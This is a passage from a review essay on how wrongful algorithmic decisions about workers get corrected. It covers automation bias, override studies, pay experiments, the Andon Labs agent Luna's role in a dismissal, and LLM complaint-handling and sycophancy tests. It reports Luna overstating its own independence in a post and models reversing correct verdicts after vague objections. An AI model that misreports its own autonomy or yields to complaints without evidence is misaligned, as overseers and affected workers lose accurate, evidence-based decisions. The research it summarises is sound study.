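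The workers could catch errors because they heard the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so it isn't clear that staff hired later would do as well. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led workers to think they didn't need to check the original records.

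The study does not report the workers' targets or pay. The county investigated around 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle. A worker who dismissed a false alarm therefore freed time for another family, but a platform reviewer who correctly restores a driver's account may get no such benefit.

### Automation bias and the case against human oversight

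The main opposing argument comes from Green (2022), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which reviews 41 such policies and the related research. Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He treats Allegheny as an exception and cites other work in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse.

Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise a case less as a result. This can lead to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert, or commission errors, in which they follow bad advice despite contrary evidence. For example, a reviewer makes a commission error if they uphold a false fraud warning against a driver even though they have dashcam footage that contradicts it.

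Green gives the example of the London police, who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, although they had no instruction to follow the system. American judges do depart from their risk-assessment tools, but often to detain people the tool would have released, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Allegheny's call workers showed no such difference in how they applied the mandatory label. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention is most needed.

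The usual remedies for automation bias don't do much either. It persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and in one experiment people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its mistakes. This fits the suspicion that an explanation in Allegheny could have kept workers from checking the records.

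Call workers in Allegheny may have done better than people in the other studies mostly because they could compare the algorithm's score with a separate account of the family. A police officer reviewing a suggested match has only the same two faces that the software had. If this is right, even a conscientious reviewer who sees only the data behind a fraud warning will catch few errors.

Green goes further and argues that a right to human review after an automated decision gives little protection. The affected person has to ask for it, often without the knowledge or the means, and has already suffered the harm by the time anyone looks. These are serious objections. His third argument is that reviewers judge algorithms badly and so will usually override them for the worse. But he defines human oversight as judgment at the moment the algorithm produces its prediction, and most of his evidence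 comes from that setting. The people in those studies weren't answering a complaint, so we can't tell from his evidence whether they would have done as badly with a passenger's message confirming the disputed trip.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests and price recommendations

Studies inside companies mostly test whether overrides benefit the company. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. An exception meant hiring one applicant while another with a better rating was not hired.

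Workers hired with the test's help stayed just over 25% longer than those hired without it, which mattered to firms where the median job lasted 99 days. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. On average, they made 22% of the exceptions open to them.

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with each other because the data can't show why a manager made any one exception. A manager who has information the test doesn't capture will make more exceptions, and so will one who is biased or overconfident. The managers who made the most exceptions had hires who left sooner. If better information were the only reason for exceptions, those managers would have had the best hires. In the firms that measured output, the researchers also found no sign that these managers' hires made up for leaving sooner by producing more per hour.

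This evidence is awkward for a worker facing a bad score, because hiring a red applicant, like reinstating a driver whom the software has flagged, gives someone a chance that the algorithm would have denied. But the finding is an average across managers and doesn't imply that every exception was a mistake. It is also a correlation. The researchers saw hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned down offers would appear to have ignored the test. They tried to limit this problem by comparing managers in similar circumstances.

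The researchers had no systematic data on the managers' incentives. Someone at the company that supplied the test told them that hiring managers often have targets or bonuses. A manager who has to fill ten places by Monday might well take an applicant the test rated yellow who can start at once. That would be a rational response to a target, but it would look like poor judgment in the data.

At the fashion retailer Zara, by contrast, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) ruled out a conflict between managers' incentives and the software's aims as the reason managers deviated from its recommendations. The software recommends markdowns for clearance sales, and it raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot. After the full launch in 2010, the managers, who were each responsible for prices across a whole country, ignored it too often. Their paper, *Believing in Analytics*, analysed seven sales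 campaigns and found that managers were still following an old rule of thumb based on how fast stock was selling, although their goal was revenue.

When managers had more prices to set, those in countries with franchised stores showed a weak tendency to accept more of the software's recommendations, as the theory of rubber-stamping predicts. Contrary to the theory, those in countries where Zara owned the stores overrode the software more often and by larger amounts. Busy people may rely on the software or on their own habits, so a platform can't assume that giving reviewers fewer cases will always change their decisions in the same direction.

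Zara then changed what the managers saw on their screens. Showing them the revenue measure that the software was maximising made no significant difference. When Zara added a reference point to help them interpret the figure, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. Among managers of company-owned stores it rose only slightly, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Zara did not have to change anyone's pay to get this increase. However, adherence doesn't measure accuracy, so these results provide little evidence about whether a manager would have caught a wrong recommendation.

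Other retail studies have mixed results. *Believing in Analytics* cites *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, an experiment at a car-parts retailer, as one of those linking departures from a recommendation to worse outcomes. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain. It also reports that overrides could do harm when managers faced pressure from stakeholders or had misaligned incentives.

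### Paying people to disagree with the software

Only an experiment that varies pay can separate the effect of pay from other differences between workplaces. For years, few did this carefully. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to late 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI. Only 47 combined a basic payment with a bonus, and researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amounts. A participant who earns a flat two dollars has little reason to check anything, so some of what the older literature calls automation bias could be an ordinary response to the pay. An earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people over-relied on AI less when more money was at stake.

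Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain how over-reliance can be rational. Let *P*ₐ be the AI's chance of being right and *P*ₕ the person's own chance if he works the case out himself. A right answer earns him *γ*, a wrong one costs him *β*, and working it out takes effort worth *λ*. He does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

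Suppose a right answer is worth 10 pence more to a person than a wrong one, and the effort of working it out costs him the equivalent of 1 penny. He then accepts the AI's answer even if it is up to 10 percentage points less reliable than his own. For example, someone who would be right 80% of the time leaves the decision to software that is right 72% of the time, even when he knows both figures. A bonus for correct answers that he works out himself removes this distortion if it equals *λ*/*P*ₕ, the cost of effort divided by his probability of being right, which is 1.25 pence here.

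They tested such bonuses on 180 people, 60 under each pay scheme. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence shown on the screen. The first group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 for solving it themselves, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

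| Result | Reward only | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less willing to accept the AI's answer outright, but barely increased the number of images they got right. When the bonus applied to every image, many participants clicked to solve the image and then entered the AI's suggestion. Some must have honestly agreed with the AI, but several admitted that they did it for the money. A platform that paid reviewers for independent reviews could expect many of them to claim they had reviewed a case independently and then submit the software's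 answer.

Holstein and colleagues stress that the targeted bonus did better where people usually beat the AI. A reader would have reason to be cautious about this result if it stood alone.

The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary *t*-test gives a value near 1.4, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. The paper's much smaller *p*-values come from a weighted test. The fall in reliance is large enough to be statistically significant under either test.

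A targeted bonus would also create a risk in a fraud team. It pays reviewers for effort on cases where the model's confidence is low, so they would be least motivated to check the cases where the model wrongly flagged a driver with high confidence.

Two larger or simpler tests of accuracy bonuses found no overall gain in accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Half of the participants could win £0.75 on top of £1.95 by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this didn't improve their accuracy. The incentive collapse that Yin and colleagues describe can't be the reason, because it arises when errors are rare, and here they were common. The prize may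 have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered human raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus didn't improve overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance.

Whether people caught an error depended far more on how hard it was to see. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for what counts. People who were sceptical of AI also let fewer errors through than those who liked it.

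In another part of the same experiment, some participants who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. They let more errors stand but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A platform that requires a written justification for every reinstatement but none for a refusal might see the same shift, with more innocent drivers staying suspended and no drop in overall accuracy.

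None of these three experiments penalised people for overriding the AI, although such a penalty raises a reviewer's threshold for doing so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no career cost under a throughput metric" for overrides among its conditions for real oversight. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) comes closer to imposing such a penalty. In its experiment, an evaluator scores workers and, in one condition, can see how often they switched to the AI's answer. Those workers have to consider how their choice will look as well as whether it is right. At a complaints desk, the equivalent would be a manager who watches how many suspensions each reviewer lifts.

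### What people want from an appeal

Experiments that study appeals from the complainant's side mostly measure opinions. In the 2022 study *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons and colleagues had people choose between review processes that differed in who carried out the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick outcome. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest process, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of winning.

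In 2020, Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether the option to appeal makes a decision seem fairer. In a large online experiment on social media moderation, they compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the forms of appeal improved how people rated the fairness, accountability or trustworthiness of the decisions, or how much control they felt they had.

Neither result measures how many wrong decisions an appeal would correct. Imagine two complaints desks that each receive 100 complaints, 40 of them from innocent drivers. The first listens patiently to everyone and reinstates 5 of the 40. The second sends curt form letters and reinstates 30. Drivers could easily rate the first desk as fairer, although it leaves 25 more innocent people without work. Ratings may also rise when a guilty driver persuades a desk to reinstate him. Similarly, an appeal process that people distrust may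 still correct a good share of errors.

Perceived fairness matters partly because people who expect a sham won't complain, so their cases never enter the complaint process. But to measure correction, a researcher has to know which decisions were wrong and count how many of them the organisation reversed.

### The missing complainant

In most override studies, no one brings new evidence through a complaint, so the person who can override the algorithm has to find any error alone. No one called the Allegheny hotline to dispute a risk score, and the rejected applicants who had been rated green never learned that a manager had passed them over. In the pay experiments, the only parties were a participant and a machine.

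A complaint changes that task in ways that could help or hurt. It tells the reviewer where to look and may supply a fact the software never had. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, people caught most of the errors they could see on the page, so a driver who sends in the right document might make an error easier to catch. But the reviewer knows that guilty drivers complain too, and because the company has already acted, reversing the decision means admitting a mistake. We therefore can't use the override rates in these studies to estimate how often a complaints desk would correct wrongful decisions.

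Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, in areas from employment to public benefits. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none. Success included settlements of $50,000 or more. The gap almost certainly exaggerates the effect of evidence, as Stewart acknowledges, because people with strong cases or good lawyers are more likely to obtain it. Stewart also did all the coding himself, and the group without evidence had only 11 cases.

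A platform could separate these effects with an experiment on old suspensions whose facts it has since established. It would show the driver's evidence to some reviewers but not to others. It would also hold some reviewers accountable only for wrongly reinstating drivers, and others for wrongly keeping drivers suspended as well. It would then compare how many innocent and how many guilty drivers each group reinstated.

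## Trials of AI systems that manage people or handle complaints

Some of the reasons human reviewers leave wrong decisions in place may not apply to a language model that manages staff or reviews complaints, because it has no bonus to earn or career to protect and can read a long file in seconds. Trials so far have found different weaknesses, mainly in what the models keep track of and how easily users can persuade them.

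### Who decides what at Andon Market

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It also advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes.

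*On Running a Real Business*, Luna's post on the shop's website, claims that the agent changes staff schedules without human approval and consults its human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The post is weak evidence because it is the agent's own description of its independence. The Next Web writes that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt.

The staff legally work for Andon Labs, not Luna, and have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, Fortune (2026) reports. On Wood's scale, scheduling at the shop would be close to high automation, but dismissal is only algorithmic assistance, because Luna recommends and people at the lab decide. The lab says its own staff intervene only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Taken literally, that rule doesn't cover the ordinary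 complaint that a manager acted lawfully and in good faith but got the facts wrong.

John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy something in June, when Luna was offline. The employee at the counter couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. About two weeks of emails followed, with failed payment links, contradictory instructions and some messages that Luna never answered. The mugs they had ordered arrived broken. In this case an employee was present but only Luna could act, whereas the usual worry at a complaints desk is that customers will reach a machine and no person.

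### The dismissal of August 2026

Under the employee handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, adds that the worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late, bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

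The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes a 14 August blog post in which Andon Labs said the agent, Luna, had lost track of the handbook. The lab eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the worker was the right fit.

Even then, Luna at first proposed only a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* as formal. A researcher pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna then reviewed the history, listed the lateness, misuse of the card, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. It offered a final warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

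People at the lab reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna had advised doing this in a conversation, which a human had to hold, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

The lab did a good deal of the managing in what was reported in headlines as an AI firing a human. It kept formal authority because it employed the worker. It also seems to have held much of the real authority, because it chose when to raise the matter and supplied the fact that changed the outcome from a warning to a dismissal. The lab called the case "a single event" and admitted that it had to remind Luna to act. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would have dismissed the worker much earlier.

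It is still unknown what happens when a worker disputes such a decision. The Star, The Next Web and TechFeed do not give the worker's version, and none of them mentions an appeal. Someone whose manager lets 11 late arrivals pass may reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies. Luna had also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened, so a dispute about when a shift began would be plausible. Nothing suggests that this worker had a good defence, and a colleague told Pirate Wires that the worker had been unreliable. But the next worker to be dismissed might have a good defence, and the only people who could hear it would be those who had prompted the dismissal.

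### The same file, seven models

Andon Labs then replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. TechFeed reports that four of the models recommended dismissal every time and that more capable models recommended it more consistently, although one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The lab later added GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for agreeing with its users, which recommended dismissal in 20% of its runs.

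With only three runs per model, a model that recommends dismissal half the time would still recommend it in all three runs one time in eight. The larger problem is that every run used the same record, so the replay shows how severe each model is when the facts are against the worker, and a severe model isn't necessarily accurate. To learn about correction, the lab would have to replay the case with a mistake in the attendance log, or with a doctor's note from the worker, and see which models changed their recommendation.

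A less publicised replay, about hiring the worker's replacement, comes closer to testing whether models take evidence into account. The applicant's file contained several warning signs, including frequent job changes. The models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 runs and counted the job changes as broad experience. When the lab reminded them how the previous employee had behaved, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

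Luna had asked for the right evidence, but it then failed to reach any of the applicant's referees. It still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as the models also did in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant would have got the job if Andon Labs had not made at least one reference a condition of hiring. A complaints process could fail in the same way if a model asked a driver for dashcam footage, never managed to open the file, and then confirmed the suspension.

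One shop with a handful of employees can't show how often AI managers make wrongful decisions, let alone how often anyone corrects them. Andon Labs also pays its staff regardless of what Luna does, and its business is studying agent failures. An ordinary employer would have less reason to look for such failures and no reason to publish them.

### Apologies, procedures and remedies

There is far more data on models that answer complaints, though the complainants are simulated. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 scenarios from real exchanges on X between customers and the service accounts of airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. One model plays the customer and another plays the service agent. The customer knows everything that went wrong but mentions only part of it at first, and how much more it reveals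 depends on how the agent responds. The conversation ends when the customer accepts a resolution or gives up.

A third model, GPT-5, then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on three kinds of justice from research on customer service. Interactional justice is how well the agent treated the customer, procedural justice is the quality of the process, and distributive justice is whether the outcome suited the failure and the harm it caused. The table gives simple averages over the five industries. "Goodwill" is the discretionary amount the agent finally offered.

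| Model | Treatment | Process | Outcome | Goodwill | Customers who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.54 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 41 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.94 | 48 | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.94 | 2.93 | 3.43 | 58 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 2.78 | 2.68 | 3.42 | 44 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.53 | 2.50 | 3.23 | 38 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.31 | 2.38 | 2.93 | 13 | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.24 | 2.19 | 2.87 | 39 | 57% |

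Every model scored higher on outcome than on treatment or process, contrary to the common suspicion that chatbots apologise without fixing the problem. Models whose replies sounded fairer also tended to provide a remedy, since the models ranked in the same order on treatment and outcome. But these scores are averages for whole models, so they don't show that the politest conversations had the best outcomes. The same judge also gave all three scores after reading the same transcript, so a courteous tone may have raised its opinion of the outcome.

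Customer acceptance is a poor measure of the remedy offered. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini have nearly equal outcome scores, but customers accepted 76% of the time with Llama and 57% with GPT-4o mini, even though Llama offered about a third as much.

Ng and colleagues also looked at when the agents first offered compensation. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had disclosed about a fifth of what had happened. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took longer but had usually made an offer by its second reply, when the customer had disclosed less than a third. When the researchers gave the agents the full story at the start, all three scores and the amounts offered rose, so some customers who settled early probably accepted too little.

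An offer of this kind provides a remedy but takes hardly any account of the complainant's evidence. That may be enough for a complaint about a cold meal. But if a driver with a false fraud warning received a £20 credit, the warning would stay on his account and the company would still believe it.

Agents tended to wait for information that never came when customers were passive, and very aggressive customers could push them into giving too much. A written procedure raised GPT-5's overall score from 3.45 to 3.92. Adding examples of past cases lowered it to 3.58, perhaps because the model had trouble reconciling the examples with the procedure.

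None of this amounts to authorised correction, because the agents had no access to company systems. The outcome score measures what an agent promised, and no one had to carry out the promise. There was no comparison with human staff, and six of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025. The customer's account comes from the same case file that defines what happened, so the agents never faced a plausible complaint from someone who had done what the company accused them of, which is the problem that troubles fraud teams most.

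### Giving way without evidence

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested models on complaints that were sometimes mistaken. In the main test, a model judged whether code met each requirement on a list, and a simulated user then objected without naming anything that had failed. The models changed their verdict on 744 (12.2%) of the 6,074 requirements that the code did meet. Their confidence dropped by about as much when they had been right as when they had been wrong, so the objection hadn't helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

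Bui's remedy is to have the model write a private record before it reads the user's reply. The record lists the model's main claims, its confidence in each, and the checks behind them. A rule then says what to do with a complaint:

- If the model was confident and the complaint is vague, it keeps its work and asks which case failed.
- If it was confident and the complaint is specific, it investigates and changes its work only if it finds an error.
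- If it was unsure, it fixes the problem the user has named, or asks a question when the user has named none.

The models reversed one correct verdict out of 6,130, or 0.02%, when they had both the record and the rule. Neither worked alone, because a model with only the rule had to judge its work again after reading the complaint, and a model with only the record still treated the objection as an order.

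It might seem that workers have nothing to fear from a reviewer who gives way too easily. But evidence uptake means that the facts can change the result, and a reviewer who reverses every contested decision gets the same result with or without them. Bui uses a measure that captures this. If *p*ꜰʀ is the share of correct decisions reversed after a mistaken complaint, and *p*ꜱᴄ the share of wrong decisions put right after a valid one, then

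balanced accuracy = ((1 − *p*ꜰʀ) + *p*ꜱᴄ) / 2.

A reviewer who always gives way (*p*ꜰʀ = *p*ꜱᴄ = 1) and one who never does (*p*ꜰʀ = *p*ꜱᴄ = 0) both score 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

Giving way to complaints can also hurt the worker directly, because customers complain too. Suppose a driver proves that a disputed trip took place and gets his account back. The passenger then writes that this is wrong, but gives no details. A reviewer who yields to whoever wrote last would suspend the driver again.

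A second test shows why the timing of the record matters. Five models each worked through the same 20 professional reports and calculations, for a total of 100 trials. In 75 trials the draft was sound and the complaint was mistaken, and in the other 25 the draft was flawed and the complaint was valid. The last column applies the formula to Bui's counts.

| When the model recorded its judgment | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts repaired | Balanced accuracy |
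|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 0.71 |
| After reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 0.75 |
| Before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 0.90 |

A model that wrote its record after reading the complaint tended to adopt the critic's view in the record. Telling models to be stubborn was not an adequate fix, because it also made them reject more valid corrections.

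In the Andon Market dismissal, Luna changed its recommendation from a warning to dismissal after one more message from a researcher. The message mentioned an earlier written warning, which Luna could look up. The lab has not reported whether a question that added no information, such as "are you sure a warning is enough?", would have had the same effect.

### From code to personnel files

A platform could copy Bui's method by having a model record its assessment of a suspension before it is given the driver's appeal. The result would probably be less impressive, for several reasons.

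In the coding tests, the model's first judgment was often good because it was based on solid evidence, such as a test that the code had passed. A fraud warning is usually based on a probability. When Bui's smaller models began a financial calculation with a wrong guess and the user then gave them a helpful hint, sticking to the recorded guess made them less accurate. A model that writes down "fraud, 96% likely" before reading the appeal may stick to the company's mistake as firmly as it sticks to a correct judgment about code.

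A programmer who says "that's wrong" can usually run the code and report what broke, so a vague complaint suggests that he may not have found an error. A worker's complaint may be vague because the company has withheld the details. Alexandru, the London driver whom Uber wrongly warned about fraud, couldn't name the trip in question because the company hadn't told him what he had supposedly done. Under Bui's rule, the model would have asked him which case failed, and he would have had no answer. The rule would be fairer if the company had to disclose its evidence first.

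Bui also noticed that in longer coding sessions, a model sometimes copied a user's earlier, mistaken complaint into its next record as though someone had verified it. In the same way, a personnel file could list a passenger's unproven allegation as an established incident a few months later.

Bui works for Google and tested only Google's Gemini models, with simulated users whose mistaken objections were mostly short. After a correction for multiple tests, 25 of the 85 main comparisons remained statistically significant, including the fall from 12.2% to 0.02%. That fall measures how well a model resists mistaken complaints, but a driver with a valid complaint depends on *p*ꜱᴄ, which the record left almost unchanged in the test on reports.

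### What the model is told to maximise

None of these trials gave an AI manager different profit or performance targets and counted how many wrongful decisions it corrected under each. That would be the obvious way to test the economic theory of complaints, in which the outcome depends on what the reviewer gains and loses. Ng and colleagues varied the agents' information and guidance and the customers' manner, but did not compare agents that had to save money with agents that didn't.

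Luna is the nearest case, since profit was its only target, but its behaviour doesn't fit the theory very well. It let 11 late arrivals pass, which a manager focused only on profit would be unlikely to do. TechFeed also reports that Luna and Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved all 26 leave requests they received. The shop has yet to make a profit. Telling a model to maximise something evidently doesn't ensure that it manages people accordingly, at least when its training has made it accommodating. The Star quotes Petersson as warning that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless and to follow goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

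Training can change how a model handles complaints. Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in two stages, first on good examples of complaint handling and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Its average score rose from 2.95 to 3.58 while the goodwill it offered fell from 86 to 45, so better handling needn't cost more. The second stage raised the score for treatment from 3.39 to 3.69 and the share of customers who accepted from 91% to 96%, but the score for the outcome fell from 3.68 to 3.60. That drop is small and may be due to chance. But a company that tracked just its costs and acceptance rate would have seen only improvement, and would have had good reason to continue the same training.

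## Workplace fieldwork: who has the power to change a decision

In many workplaces, a worker who disputes what the software has recorded takes the matter to a supervisor. Experiments can't reproduce that conversation well, because a real supervisor has targets to meet and has to keep working with the person who complained. Researchers who interview workers and managers can find out who has the power to change a decision and what might stop that person from using it. But their samples are small and they usually hear only one side of a dispute, so their work doesn't show how often wrongful decisions get corrected.

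### Explaining idle minutes at Amazon

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports on two years of research into Amazon's American warehouses. It draws on three online communities run by workers and on interviews with 16 workers at 16 warehouses in 12 states. All 16 had started in the lowest grade, as packers, stowers or pickers. Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers and had no access to the warehouses.

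Amazon's software calculates a worker's rate in items per hour from their scans. It also records "time off task" when it detects more than three to five minutes of inactivity. The worker may have been idle, the scanner may have logged them out, or a conveyor may have stopped. The worker has to explain the gap to a manager, who decides whether to clear it. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task leads to instant dismissal.

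These workers have one advantage over Alexandru, the Uber driver who spoke to a phone agent with no power over his fraud warning. A warehouse manager can listen to the explanation and also correct the record. But nothing in the workers' accounts suggests that he has to. One worker said managers sometimes believed him and sometimes told him it was his own fault and gave him a verbal warning. Another, whose working time the system had logged as an hour-long break, thought she had been lucky to have a decent relationship with management.

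The worker often has only his word, so whether a manager believes him may depend on whether the manager likes him. A stopped conveyor should be easier to prove, since managers presumably know when the site's equipment fails. But the worker still has to raise it, because the system counts an unexplained gap against him.

Some workers avoid having to appeal to a manager. A stower who needs a few minutes away can ask a friend at the next station to scan an item for him before the system records too long a gap. Some pickers open a menu screen before they go to the bathroom, because time on that screen doesn't count towards the gap between scans. These methods are more reliable than an appeal, since no manager has to approve a gap that never appears in the data. They also hide the problem, because if every stower in a warehouse covered for his neighbours, the time limit would appear from the records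 to suit everyone.

Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers found satisfaction in beating their quotas and the company got more output. They expect Amazon to tolerate most of the tricks because they help keep productivity rates high.

### The manager's own numbers

Managers also have targets to meet. One worker described a measure called throughput per hour, which is total volume divided by total hours, and said that managers edit employees' records to "hide hours" that would make the managers look bad. If that is true, managers can already change a record and do so when it benefits them.

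An invented example shows how this measure could affect a complaint. A team that handles 10,000 items in 100 hours scores 100. If its manager recodes ten of those hours as something the measure ignores, the score rises to 111. If he instead agrees to change a worker's wrongly logged one-hour break back into working time, the score falls to 99, so the target would give him a reason to refuse. It would give him no reason to refuse to excuse a few idle minutes, because that wouldn't change the total hours. This assumes that breaks don't count as hours, which may not be true at every site.

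The worker was also guessing at the managers' motives. People who had helped to run a shift gave better evidence. One, a former process assistant who had directed pickers, said she tried to balance their days, but when volume was high she would leave someone picking for ten hours and forget even to say hello. She was describing her own behaviour, so this is good evidence that a heavy workload makes it harder to pay attention to individuals. It isn't evidence that she turned down a justified request, and she didn't say she had.

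Another worker had handled data showing that pickers in a certain aisle were 10% slower. He said that dealing with so many numbers had led him to stop caring who the pickers were. The organisation's data could have helped a slow picker from that aisle explain his rate, but the picker probably didn't know about it and would have had to rely on his manager to make the connection.

### When only disagreement needs a defence

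A supervisor may believe the worker and still hesitate because he would have to justify the exception to someone else. *From Tool to Agent* is based on interviews with 16 American workers: six doctors, five bank staff, and five people whose work involved software for scheduling, hiring or allocating resources. The doctors saw it as a normal part of their job to evaluate the AI's output and override it when necessary. In the last group, by contrast, a recruiting director said that the AI's recommendation becomes the starting point and that anyone who disagrees has to explain why to the team, whereas going along with it required little explanation.

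This raises the reviewer's threshold from the economic theory, except that the cost of reversing a decision here is embarrassment or extra work.

Monitoring can make it harder for workers to override the software. Two crew members at chain restaurants that used scheduling software described checks they had experienced. One said a person came in once a week to check that staff were following it. The other said staff obeyed for a while after being nagged, then went back to doing what they preferred. These overrides were unofficial, and nothing in either account suggests that they ever changed the schedule. The second crew member also suspected that the software gave the best station to the fastest worker, but he had no way to find out.

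There is some reason to make people justify exceptions. A supply-chain analyst in the same study complained that colleagues who ignore the system's output cause problems for everyone else. A supervisor who lets one person leave early may leave another with twice the work, and a written reason at least lets someone check whether he favoured a friend. But this doesn't justify requiring reasons only for exceptions. A firm could also require a supervisor to explain a refusal whenever the worker has supplied evidence, so that either choice would take some effort.

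The bank staff had less freedom to act than anyone else in the study. Software approved or refused loans, and the staff had to tell customers the result. Two of the five, both branch managers, described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem. The software gave them few ways to add this context or change the result. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he could only tell the other that he was sorry. These customers had reached someone who listened and perhaps agreed with them but couldn't change the decision.

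*Caught in the Loop* (2026), by Furkan Özdemir and colleagues, is about frontline supervisors under algorithmic management. According to the summary in *From Tool to Agent*, these supervisors take the blame for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. *A Taxonomy Of Algorithmic Co-Supervision* (2026), by three of the same four authors, Ozdemir, Alizadeh and Benlian, proposes a classification of such arrangements. It describes authority as shifting from human supervisors alone to various forms of joint control by people and algorithms.

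Workers say that Amazon's managers can edit the data, which seems to contradict this, but clearing 20 minutes of idle time changes only one entry for one person. Nothing in the workers' accounts suggests that a manager can change the time limit or the rate that everyone has to meet. A supervisor may therefore seem powerful to workers without having any control over the rule that makes them keep coming to him.

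*From Tool to Agent* can't establish how much of this is due to the software. Nearly all the people who had to relay a machine's decisions worked in banking, where lending rules might have prevented them from changing those decisions even without the software. The researchers also didn't interview the executives who had decided how much discretion to leave their staff.

### What delivery platforms learn from couriers

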